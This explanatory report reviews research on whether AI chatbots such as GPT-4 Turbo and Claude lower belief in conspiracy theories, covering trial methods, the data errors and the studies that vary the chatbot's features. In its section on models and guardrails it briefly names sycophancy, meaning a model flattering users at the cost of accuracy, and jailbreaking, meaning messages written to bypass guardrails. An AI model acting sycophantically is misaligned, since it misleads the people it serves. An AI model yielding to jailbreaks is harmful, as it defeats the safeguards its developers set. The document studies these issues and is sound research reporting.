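# Whether AI systems can be designed to spread truth rather than misinformation across a population

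## The question and the terms needed to follow it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. A person who discusses their belief in a false conspiracy theory with a chatbot may become better informed, keep the same view, or find new reasons for it. Whether AI systems can spread truth rather than misinformation across a population depends on how these conversations turn out and how many take place.

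Suppose a woman who believes that the United States government staged the 1969 moon landing types out her reasons to a chatbot, and it replies to them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand cite estimates that as much as half of the US population believes some conspiracy theory. Conversations like hers will leave the public better informed only if she ends up closer to the truth, the chatbot gives her correct facts, and enough people like her start such conversations.

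### Conspiracy theories and misinformation

A conspiracy theory is a claim that people secretly worked together to bring about an event or to hide it. Unlike many definitions, this one leaves open whether the claim is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* ranks the competing definitions by strength. The weakest covers any theory that involves a conspiracy, including the correct explanation of a surprise party and that of Watergate, the 1972 burglary of Democratic Party offices that President Nixon's White House covered up. Wikipedia's July 2019 definition was much stronger and excluded Watergate, because it required that other explanations be more probable. Psychologists mostly use definitions of intermediate strength. *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka, 2017) defines conspiracy theories as explanations for important events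 that involve secret plots by powerful and malevolent groups. A later definition from Douglas and Sutton, which *Fighting fire with fire* adopts, adds that such claims are "epistemically risky", meaning they have a high chance of being wrong.

Conspiracy theories are likely to be false, but some are true. Douglas and colleagues point out that corporate and political elites have repeatedly conspired against the public interest, and that conspiracy theories helped to expose them. A chatbot that talked everyone out of every conspiracy theory would have misled a reader who suspected the Watergate cover-up in 1972. The goal for an AI system is therefore accurate belief, which means reducing belief in false theories while maintaining or increasing belief in true ones.

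Philosophers have debated a version of this problem for decades. Generalists hold that being a conspiracy theory counts against a claim before anyone looks at the details, while particularists want each theory judged on its own evidence. AI developers face a similar choice, because they can instruct a model to oppose anything that resembles a conspiracy theory or to weigh each one separately. Weighing each theory is hard because competent conspirators leave few traces, so missing evidence proves little by itself. The philosopher Brian Keeley's partial solution, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that a theory loses credibility if diligent searches find nothing where similar searches in similar cases did find something.

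Misinformation is the wider term. It covers false or misleading information on any subject, including paltering, which means misleading someone by selecting and arranging true statements. The 150 academics who answered *A survey of expert views on misinformation* defined misinformation as false and misleading information but split over whether the speaker's intention matters. The National Academies' expert committee left intention out of its definition in *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), reasoning that intention belongs to the person, not the claim, and is hard to establish once many people have passed the claim on. The committee counts a claim about science as misinformation if it conflicts with the weight of accepted scientific evidence "at the time". Untrue information from someone who knows it is untrue is called disinformation.

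Those last words matter for chatbots because the consensus can change. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, but it later shifted to airborne transmission. A chatbot that kept giving the early answer would have begun to spread misinformation, even though its output stayed the same.

### Models, system prompts and guardrails

The AI systems in question are large language models (LLMs). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an LLM as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as generating, translating or summarising. A developer turns a model into a chatbot by adding a chat window and, usually, content filters.

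Hallucination and sycophancy are two known faults of LLMs that can make their answers less accurate. A model hallucinates when it presents inaccurate or misleading information as fact. Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter or validate users, even at the cost of accuracy. In replying to the woman with the moon-landing theory, a hallucinating model could invent a detail about the Apollo programme, and a sycophantic one could congratulate her on her scepticism.

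A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator, the company or person running the chatbot, gives the model before the user's first message. Users usually do not see it. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the prompt in the apps for its model Claude opens every conversation, supplies up-to-date information and encourages behaviour such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, and some chats with web search turned off use this version. It does not publish the versions behind other chats. Its updates to the apps' prompt do not apply to the developer interface, through which outside programmers connect to the model. Claude may therefore behave differently when a researcher tests it through that interface than it does in the app.

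Guardrails are limits that developers build into a system by training or filtering, so that it refuses or redirects some requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls them "built-in safety constraints". Limits that come from training stay in the model even when an operator rewrites the system prompt, which can take only a minute. Users can sometimes bypass guardrails with messages written for that purpose, a practice called jailbreaking.

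### How the studies measure a change of belief

Most of the experiments measure belief with a simple rating. Each participant describes a conspiracy theory in their own words, which is called the focal belief, and rates it before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). If a participant who believes the moon landing was a hoax goes from 80 to 64, she still thinks it was probably a hoax, but her belief has fallen by 16 points, or 20 percent of its starting value. Researchers report both figures, and they are easy to confuse.

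Ratings can change for reasons unrelated to any argument. Some people answer carelessly the first time, and others reconsider only because they are asked again. To separate these changes from the conversation's effect, researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which has the conversation under study, or a control group, which does something comparable. In the study by Costello and colleagues, the control group had a similarly structured chat with the same AI about a neutral topic. If ratings fall by 12 points in the treatment group and by 2 in the control group, the conversation accounts for 10 points of the drop.

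Studies that use different scales need a common unit, and the usual one is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out people's answers are. Dividing the difference between two groups' averages by the SD gives a figure that statisticians call Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ SD

With a difference of 10 points and an SD of 20, *d* is 0.5. Ratings will tend to vary less in a study that admits only people who rate their theory above 50 than in a sample of the whole public, so the same 10-point difference gives a larger *d*. Two studies can therefore report different effects in SDs even when their participants' ratings changed by the same number of points.

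The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, including those who never received it. It matters in studies outside the laboratory, where people can decline the treatment. Suppose 1,000 people are offered a conversation, and the 100 who accept lower their ratings by 10 points while the other 900 don't change theirs. The intention-to-treat effect is 1 point. Looking only at the 100 would show a larger effect, but people who accept such an offer probably differ from people who refuse it, so comparing the two groups would mix the effect of the conversation with the differences that already existed between them.

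### Why researchers expected believers to resist

For years the dominant view in psychology was that evidence would do little to change the mind of the woman in the example. This view rested mainly on research into what conspiracy theories offer the people who believe them. Douglas and colleagues sort the motives into epistemic ones (wanting to understand and be certain), existential ones (wanting to feel safe and in control) and social ones (wanting to think well of oneself and one's group). Consistent with this, conspiracy belief rose in experiments when researchers made participants feel unable to control outcomes and fell when they affirmed participants' sense of control. People on the losing side of politics also appear more prone to it. On this view, people want to keep a belief that meets such needs, so they find ways to discount the facts against it. Psychologists call this one-sided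 handling of evidence motivated reasoning. The motive to keep the belief is stronger when it is also part of a person's identity as a member of a group.

The same review gives a reason to doubt this argument. Douglas and colleagues found little sign that conspiracy theories satisfy the needs that draw people to them, and judged the theories "more appealing than satisfying". In experiments, exposure to the theories lowered people's sense of control. People are less likely to cling to a belief for comfort if it doesn't comfort them, though the participants in those experiments were mostly students and survey panellists who did not already hold such theories.

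Conspiracy theories also resist correction because they predict a cover-up, so believers can treat a debunker as an accomplice. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) note in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* that even a lack of evidence can count in a theory's favour, as a sign that the conspirators hid it well. The beliefs are also stable over time. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?* cites seven monthly surveys with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, which means that roughly nine tenths of the variation in answers was between different people and only a tenth was within the same person over time. This stability shows only that people seldom change their minds in ordinary life, where few of them ever meet a detailed reply to their own reasons.

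The most direct evidence came from attempts to correct false beliefs. O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and concluded that most interventions did not work. Counterarguments produced effects between 0.05 and 0.37 standard deviations (SD). Appeals to empathy had the smallest effect, and factual rebuttals that also explained the motives and fallacies behind conspiracy thinking had the largest. Refuting a theory before people had met it did far better, reaching 1.3 SD, as did a three-month university course on telling science from pseudoscience, which reached 1.07 SD. But both are of little use in a brief conversation with someone who already believes the theory.

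A larger meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, found a similar result. In *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, Stasielowicz combined 56 samples totalling 27,996 people and estimated an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20. He rated 82 percent of the studies as being at high risk of bias. One reason, according to Dolan (2026) in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, is that participants who read arguments against a conspiracy theory can guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

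Even before researchers tested chatbots, *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* reported that rational arguments modestly lowered belief, contrary to "common wisdom". A pattern not visible in Stasielowicz's averages also suggests that arguments can reduce belief. Interventions did better when they checked a theory's specific claims, including dates and numbers, and when their content matched the belief the researchers measured.

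Costello and colleagues put forward a rival explanation that fits this pattern. Committed believers often know their subject well and can list more evidence than a sceptic can answer, though much of it is wrong or misread. They also differ in the evidence they cite. One person doubts the moon landing because the flag seems to wave in the photographs, and another because of the radiation that the astronauts had to cross. An article about the flag gives the second person no reason to reconsider. On this account, the earlier corrections failed because they were generic, and believers might respond to evidence that addressed their own reasons.

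The old results don't show which of the two explanations is right, because both predict that a general rebuttal will have little effect. A fair test has to answer each believer's own evidence. That is prohibitively slow for human fact-checkers, who write one article for all readers. Researchers had also never tested street epistemology, a method of conversation that explores how someone came to a belief, on a large representative sample because, as Meyer and colleagues explain, long interactive conversations cost too much. An LLM can draw on a wide range of information to answer whatever the user raises, at any hour, which is why Costello, Pennycook and Rand used one for the experiment they published in *Science* in 2024.

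### Three separate conditions

Moving people toward the truth requires more than lowering their belief in false claims. Meyer and colleagues asked people, in a part of their study that involved no chatbot, to reflect on their reservations about ordinary statements, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Belief in these statements fell about as much as belief in conspiracy theories did among people who reflected on those. A technique like this lowers belief in whatever claim it is applied to, so it would appear to succeed in an experiment that tested only false theories. To show that a technique moves people toward the truth, an experiment must also include true claims and find that belief in them persists.

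Researchers need to fact-check the model's claims separately, because a false statement can persuade as well as a true one. If a chatbot invents a document that refutes the moon-landing theory, the woman's rating may drop from 80 to 40, and researchers will count her as corrected even though she now believes in a document that does not exist. Accuracy in a debunking conversation is also weak evidence of accuracy when people ask chatbots everyday questions about news, health or elections, where no researcher has written the instructions.

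People then have to use the system. Take-up is the share of those offered a conversation or a tool who use it, and experiments provide almost no evidence about it because they recruit participants and generally pay them. Outside an experiment, someone who believes a conspiracy theory and thinks debunkers are part of the plot has a reason never to start the conversation. Fact-checks on a social media platform appear beside posts that people are already looking at, so their effects need to be measured separately. High take-up is useful only if the system is accurate, since a persuasive chatbot with unreliable facts would do more damage if many people used it.

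## The first trials of an AI that argues against conspiracy theories

In January 2024, Costello and colleagues began testing whether an LLM could lower people's belief in a conspiracy theory by responding to the evidence they gave for it. In two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, belief fell by about 20 percent on average. Only the first experiment included later follow-ups, and belief was still lower after two months. *Science* published the results that September. In June 2026 the journal warned readers about errors in the data. The researchers have since released a corrected dataset, and they still report a fall of about 20 percent using it.

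### The procedure, step by step

The participants were American adults from Connect, CloudResearch's panel of paid survey takers. The researchers matched the sample to the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Each person first answered a short writing question, which the researchers used to screen out bots and people unwilling to write at any length.

Participants then described a conspiracy theory they found credible and, on the next page, the evidence or events that had led them to it. One participant who thought the moon landings were fake wrote that the Van Allen radiation belts would have killed the astronauts. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence that asserted the belief without calling it a conspiracy theory. Each participant rated that sentence from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded people who said the summary was inaccurate, people who named no actual conspiracy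 theory and people who gave a rating below 50.

Participants knew they would be talking to an AI. The model received the theory, the rating and the participant's written reasons, which served as the opening message. Its system prompt instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the user to stop believing the theory, using simple language and working from the user's own reasoning. The model and the participant then exchanged three rounds of messages. The model could not browse the internet. Its replies often ran to hundreds of words because the researchers set no length limit. The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average, and the participant then rated the same sentence again.

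The researchers randomly assigned 60 percent of participants to this conversation and 40 percent to a control group. People in the control group also described and rated a theory, but then talked with the model about the American medical system or firefighters, or debated with it whether cats are better than dogs, with the model disagreeing with the participant. Results did not differ significantly among the three control conversations, which suggests that arguing with an AI does not by itself make people doubt a conspiracy theory.

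### One conversation

Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprinted the chatbot's exchange with a participant who believed that aliens had appeared at a shopping mall in Miami. The media had reported a fight among juveniles. The participant asked why every police officer in the city would turn up for a fight without weapons, and mentioned a video of what looked like an alien. The participant first rated their belief at 78.

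In its first reply, the model responded to both pieces of evidence. It wrote that police often send many officers to a crowded place in case a fight gets worse, and that a video can be altered or show a costume or a shadow. It added that a real encounter would probably have drawn attention from scientists around the world.

This did not satisfy the participant, who brought up a photograph of a figure surrounded by police and asked why nobody had been arrested and why the place was so brightly lit. The model replied that officers use bright lights to see and to deter further trouble, and that they might have questioned the figure and let them go. It then appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is often the right one, and suggested that an exaggerated report of a fight was simpler than a hidden alien visit. The participant agreed. After a last message from the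 model, which mostly encouraged them to stay curious, the participant rated the theory at 12.

A printed article could not have done this, because the question about the lights came up only halfway through the conversation. But the model had very little information about what had happened at the mall, and nearly everything it offered was a possibility rather than a verified detail. The 66-point fall followed an argument about which explanation was more likely.

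Other conversations relied more on facts that anyone can check. *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes a participant who doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the World Trade Center because it does not melt steel. The model explained that the fuel burns at up to 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, which is hot enough to weaken steel. Another participant thought Lee Harvey Oswald lacked the skill to shoot President Kennedy, and learned that Oswald had been a sharpshooter in the Marines and fired from about 90 yards away. *Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 participants, varied features of the conversation to find out which ones matter.

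Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to check the model's accuracy on all 128 claims in example conversations covering the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias. This is good evidence that the model did not persuade people mainly by making things up, but the sample is small. Even if the claims had been a random sample, the actual rate of false claims could be up to about 2.3 percent (3 ÷ 128, a standard approximation). Checking individual claims is also a weak test of conversations like the one about Miami, because the statement that a figure "could have been" in costume can be rated true even if the figure was not in costume.

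### What the experiments found

The table gives the results in the accepted manuscript, which predates the correction.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | January | February and March |
| Fall in belief beyond the control group's | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Average fall after the debunking conversation | 21.4% | 19.4% |
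| Average fall after the control conversation | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Cohen's *d* | 1.15 | 0.79 |

In Study 1, 27.4 percent of the people who had the debunking conversation ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group.

Study 2 mostly repeated Study 1, with changes meant to rule out other explanations. Participants in Study 1 first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, which might have prompted some of them to endorse a theory they would not otherwise have thought of. Costello and colleagues dropped the list and asked about conspiracy theories less directly. They also disabled pasting, so that participants could not easily have another chatbot write their answers.

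A further worry is that people may rate a theory unusually high just after writing a defence of it, and then drift back. The list in Study 1 allowed a check on this, because 303 participants chose a theory that closely resembled one they had already rated before writing anything. Measured from that earlier rating, belief still fell 12.0 points more than in the control group.

Measured in points, these effects are roughly four to six times the average for earlier interventions, which Stasielowicz found to be equivalent to about 3 points. The values of *d* exaggerate the gap, because the researchers admitted only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so the ratings had a standard deviation of only about 15 points (16.8 ÷ 1.15). Even the comparison in points overstates the chatbot's advantage, because many of the earlier studies tested people who did not already believe the theory and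 so had less room to change.

The effect did not differ significantly between types of theory. Belief fell by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19 and by 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. However, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud*, a University of Maryland study, reported that AI rebuttals rarely persuaded people to give up strongly held views.

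Belief in theories that the conversation had not covered also fell. In Study 1, participants' average rating of the listed theories, excluding any that matched their own, fell by 3.1 points after the debunking conversation and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. For theories that participants had believed at the start, ratings fell by 9.4 points after the debunking conversation and by 3.3 points in the control group. Two months later, the groups still differed by 5.3 points.

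This wider scepticism would be a drawback if it extended to conspiracies that really happened, but there is little evidence on whether it does. In Study 2, 1.2 percent of participants, fewer than 20 people, named a true conspiracy, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret experiments on unwitting people. The model was told to argue against these theories too, yet belief in them rose by an estimated 6.5 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Rand told the Los Angeles Times that the model "was essentially following facts". The effect differed significantly from the effect on false theories, which is encouraging, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that these conversations don't weaken belief in true conspiracies. Study 2 also didn't test a model told to argue for conspiracy theories, which *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*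 (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) did later.

### The errors in the data

In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that alerts readers to a problem while the journal looks into it. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned that some of the paper's exact values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They investigated and found that the manuscript and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that a code-merging error had added extra rows to the dataset.

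Screening matters in this study because it determines who counts as a believer. Someone who rates a theory at 30 has far less room to fall than someone who rates it at 90, so including the wrong people could shift the average in either direction. The accepted manuscript already had inconsistent participant counts. Its methods section lists 774 for Study 1 and 1,553 for Study 2, a total of 2,327, but its abstract gives 2,190.

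The researchers sent *Science* a corrected analysis built from the raw data. They reported that its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and "substantive size". Costello said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that none of the findings or conclusions would change.

The corrected data became public on 29 September 2026 in an update to *Data from*, the archive that Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) keep for the paper. After consistent screening, Study 1 has 748 participants and Study 2 has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, 2,044 rated their theory both before and after the conversation, about 7 percent fewer than the 2,190 in the original abstract. The archive's abstract still includes the estimate that belief fell by about 20 percent and the finding that the fall lasted two months. The more precise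 figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points come from the uncorrected analysis and may change somewhat.

This update comes from the researchers and is not a correction issued by *Science*. In June the journal was still evaluating the new results, and no later decision appears in the archive's documentation.

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College who was not part of the team, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is the best reason to think the errors did not create the effect, since mistakes in the original dataset could not have affected those experiments. The Retraction Watch article gives no sample sizes or effects for them, so they support the existence of the effect more than its size. Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun a paper's full analysis from its data and code before accepting it, which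 might have caught the problem in 2024.

### Changed minds or obliging answers

Correct data could still mislead if participants guessed which answer the researchers wanted and gave it, a problem Dolan warned of in debunking studies generally. The control group does not solve this problem, because people who chatted about firefighters had no reason to think their rating of a moon-landing theory should fall.

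The follow-ups count against this explanation, since a passing wish to be agreeable should fade over two months. The fall in belief in other theories is weaker evidence against it, because a participant eager to please might lower those ratings too. Rand told Nieman Lab about a further test, then unpublished, in which the researchers told participants that the AI would try to talk them out of their belief. The effect was just as large. If it came from participants guessing the study's purpose, announcing that purpose should have made it larger. But most people had probably guessed the purpose in the original experiments, so the announcement would probably have made little difference either way.

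Watching what people do would be a better test. Costello and colleagues tried this by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking whether the participant wanted to sign it. But many of the petitions didn't oppose the theory. For a participant who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model wrote a petition demanding more openness about aliens. When the researchers had other people rate 404 of the petitions, a majority of raters judged only 49 percent to be against the theory, and the researchers abandoned the measure.

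After the debunking conversation, participants said they were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promote their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believe it. Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly, but it was low to begin with. A participant who wants to please can adjust answers about intentions as easily as a belief rating, so these results do little to show whether people really changed their minds. The strongest evidence that they did is still that the effect lasted two months.

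### Who took part and who came back

Only Study 1 tested whether the effect lasted, because the researchers did not contact Study 2 participants again. About 16 percent of Study 1 participants were missing at the 10-day follow-up and about 32 percent at two months. Dropout rates were almost equal in the two groups, and those who left the debunking group had started with similar levels of belief to those who stayed. Among those who returned, belief in the chosen theory had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation.

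Even with similar starting points, people who went back to their old view may have been less likely to complete the follow-up. Costello and colleagues therefore assumed that the 14 percent of participants they counted as not completing it had gone all the way back to their first rating, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. Applying the same assumption to the 32 percent missing at two months leaves roughly 11 points (68 percent of 16.8). Dropouts could therefore account for part of the lasting effect, but not most of it.

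It is less clear whether the results apply to people who do not take paid surveys. The researchers list this as a limitation, and add that they did not test people who are active in conspiracy groups. They also screened out people who wrote poorly or failed attention checks, which narrowed the sample further. They repeated the procedure with participants from Lucid, a survey marketplace whose members tend to pay less attention. Only 211 of 901 people passed the attention screening, and 101 of those had a suitable theory. Belief among those 101 fell by 11.0 points, but there was no control group.

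Some evidence from unpaid people comes from debunkbot.com, a website the researchers set up so that anyone could try the chatbot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from the site that Costello had shared with him. After the conversation, 61 percent of users were less certain of their theory, 23 percent were as certain as before and 17 percent were more certain.

The data cannot show much more than that, because the site had no control group, most visitors left without finishing a conversation, and about a third of those who finished withheld their data. The remaining users were also very different from the general public. About 68 percent identified as Democrats of some kind, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. Some rated their belief in their theory at zero from the start, so the conversation could not lower it.

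### What a 20 percent fall means for one person

Participants in the debunking group of Study 1 began with an average rating of about 84. A fall of 21 percent takes that to about 66, on a scale where 75 means "probably true", so the average participant still leaned towards the theory after the conversation. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent who studies conspiracy beliefs, told the Los Angeles Times that most people kept their belief despite a respectful chatbot and good factual rebuttals, and that he saw "more resistance than there is open-mindedness" in the results. Costello himself told Axios that the chatbot is "not a miracle cure" (*Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024).

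An average also doesn't show how much any one person changed. Ratings would fall by 17 points on average if everyone became a little less sure and dropped 17 points, or if a quarter of people gave up the theory and dropped 68 points while the rest did not change. The real results are a mixture. The participant with the Miami theory dropped 66 points, while 9 percent of users in Dollman's data gave a rating of 100 both before and after the conversation, which was the most common pair of ratings.

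Some of this variation is predictable. In the manuscript, the effect varied with how strongly people believed at the start, and it shrank as the theory became more important to their view of the world. Participants who gave their theory the highest importance rating lowered their belief by 5.8 points more than the control group (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). The effect on these believers, whom debunkers most want to reach, could therefore be close to zero or nearly as large as the average in Study 2. *MIT study*, Walsh's article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, reported instead that the conversations worked equally well on strong and weak beliefs.

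People who trusted AI and public institutions more also changed their minds more. But using a statistical model, Costello and colleagues estimated a typical fall in belief of about 10 points even for participants with minimal trust in AI.

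## Why these conversations change minds, and when they do less

The 2024 trial compared a debunking conversation with a chat about an unrelated subject, so it could not show which part of the conversation changed people's minds. The chatbot gave evidence, but it was also polite, wrote long replies, answered each objection and may have seemed neutral. Later experiments varied these features separately. Removing the evidence and reasoning weakened the effect by about two thirds. Telling people that the chatbot was biased against their political party weakened a similar effect by about a quarter.

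### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand randomly assigned people who believed a conspiracy theory to one of eight versions of the procedure, all using GPT-4. The 2025 version of the paper reports 1,297 participants. A November 2026 version, whose figures the table uses, reports 1,290 and adds a second experiment.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
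|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 points |
| Inform only | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Short replies | Told the AI to be as brief as it could while still persuading | 13.8 |
| Debate | Presented the conversation to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Announced aim | Warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| General summary | Left participants' own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
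| Early rating | Asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| No evidence | Told the AI to persuade without evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the no-evidence version differed from the standard one by more than chance could explain. After the no-evidence conversation, 5.7 percent of believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 16.5 percent after the standard one. The 2025 version of *Just the facts* described the no-evidence result as a null effect, but the newer estimate is a small drop in belief of 3.8 points, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 6.3. This experiment had no control group. In the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who only chatted about an unrelated topic, so part of the 3.8-point drop would probably have occurred without any debunking.

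The general summary and the early rating tested whether the wording or timing of the questions had produced the earlier results. A participant who concedes that the waving flag proves nothing may still think the moon landing was a hoax, but her rating will fall if the statement she rates mentions the flag. Belief fell just as far when the statement left such details out, so people were doubting the theory and not only their evidence for it. Announcing the aim tested whether participants were just being obliging, the kind of check Rand had described to Nieman Lab, and it made no detectable difference.

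Each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so a debate framing or a friendlier tone could add or subtract a few points without the experiment showing it. The results do show that a large effect doesn't depend on any of these features. For each version except the one without evidence, the researchers put the probability that it kept at least half of the standard effect at 97 percent or more.

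Telling the AI to be brief cut its side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 and its factual claims from about 26 to 18, without reducing the effect. This is evidence against the idea that the chatbot persuades people by overwhelming them with text, though 18 claims is still a lot for one short conversation. Warmth also seems to matter little. When the researchers told the AI only to inform, it made far less effort to build rapport, and belief fell just as much.

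The no-evidence conversations are harder to interpret because the AI replaced facts with stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, while still telling participants that their theory was false. In 91 percent of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. The conversations contained an average of 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Some participants may have found the appeals preachy, which could partly explain the weak result.

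The researchers also compared what the AI wrote in different conversations. Belief fell by 4.9 points more for each standard deviation of extra evidence and rebuttal in the AI's first message, and by 3.2 points more for each standard deviation of extra references to sources and experts. Rapport made almost no difference. This comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment, because some theories are easier to refute with documented facts and may also be easier to give up.

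### Does it matter who seems to be talking?

A chatbot's power to change minds does not seem to depend on people seeing it as a neutral machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, although GPT-4o wrote every reply. They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like tone. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, and neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference.

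An "expert" could be a human or an AI. In comments afterwards, 45 percent of the "expert" group described a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin said the source of an argument could still matter in other settings (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

Whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human did matter in an experiment by a separate team in the Netherlands and Germany. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 British and American adults who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19, all from a pool of people with negative attitudes to the vaccine. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the theory. Some participants knew they were talking to an AI, and others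 thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers expected belief to fall more among those who knew it was an AI. Instead, belief fell by 7.9 points more than in the control group among those participants, and by 13.8 points more than in the control group among those who thought they were talking to a human.

Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for about two thirds of the gap between the labels. But they gave those ratings after the conversation, so people who had changed their minds may have rated their partner more favorably as a result. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, but made no matching exclusion from the AI group. If suspicious people are harder to persuade, the measured gap is too large.

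Ballot and colleagues suggest that the two studies got different results because health matters more to people personally and because the public has grown warier of chatbots. The choice of human may also have mattered, since a trainee seems less likely than an "expert" to have an official line to defend. Neither study supports the idea that debunking works because people see AI as impartial, since the AI label made no difference in one and was a disadvantage in the other.

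*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a more direct test, which changed how neutral the chatbot seemed before the conversation started. The participants were 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with this one, so the warning made the chatbot's effect 28 percent smaller (confidence interval 16 to 40). People who read the warning also wrote more and argued more.

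Perceived neutrality therefore affects how much people change their minds, but most of the change remains without it. The pattern is similar for trust in AI, as it was in the 2024 trial. Costello, Pennycook and Rand pooled that trial's data with a newer experiment for *Just the facts*, and the effect was still 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average.

An AI's tone may affect whether people want to talk to it more than whether it changes their minds. Rand told The Wall Street Journal about experiments, not yet written up at the time, in which the AI was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions were equally effective. The condescending version was somewhat less effective when people knew they were talking to an AI. It was just as effective when they thought they were talking to an expert, though people were less interested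 in talking to a condescending expert.

The studies by Ballot and by DiGiuseppe are especially important because so much of the other evidence comes from one team. Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked on the 2024 trial, *Just the facts*, the study with Boissin, and trials on antisemitism, election fraud and recent assassinations. Their list, *Human-AI dialogue research*, also includes working papers on subjects such as climate change, HPV vaccination and charitable giving. The outside team that studied COVID-19 theories found a similar but smaller effect, 7.9 points under the AI label compared with 16.8 and 12.3 points in the two experiments of the 2024 trial.

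### Beliefs tied to prejudice and party

Facts might be useless against conspiracy theories that are closely tied to hostility toward a group. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Their January 2025 experiment included 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk it. A control group talked with the same model about working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it.

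Belief fell 13.1 points more after the debunking conversation than in the control group (confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7), close to the 2024 results for ordinary conspiracy theories. The conversation also reduced belief 9.3 points more than the bare warning did. Rand told The Wall Street Journal about one participant who believed that Jews control the media. The chatbot listed major media companies without Jewish owners and, when the participant brought up Meta, described its institutional investors and board. The participant's belief rating fell from 89 to 20.

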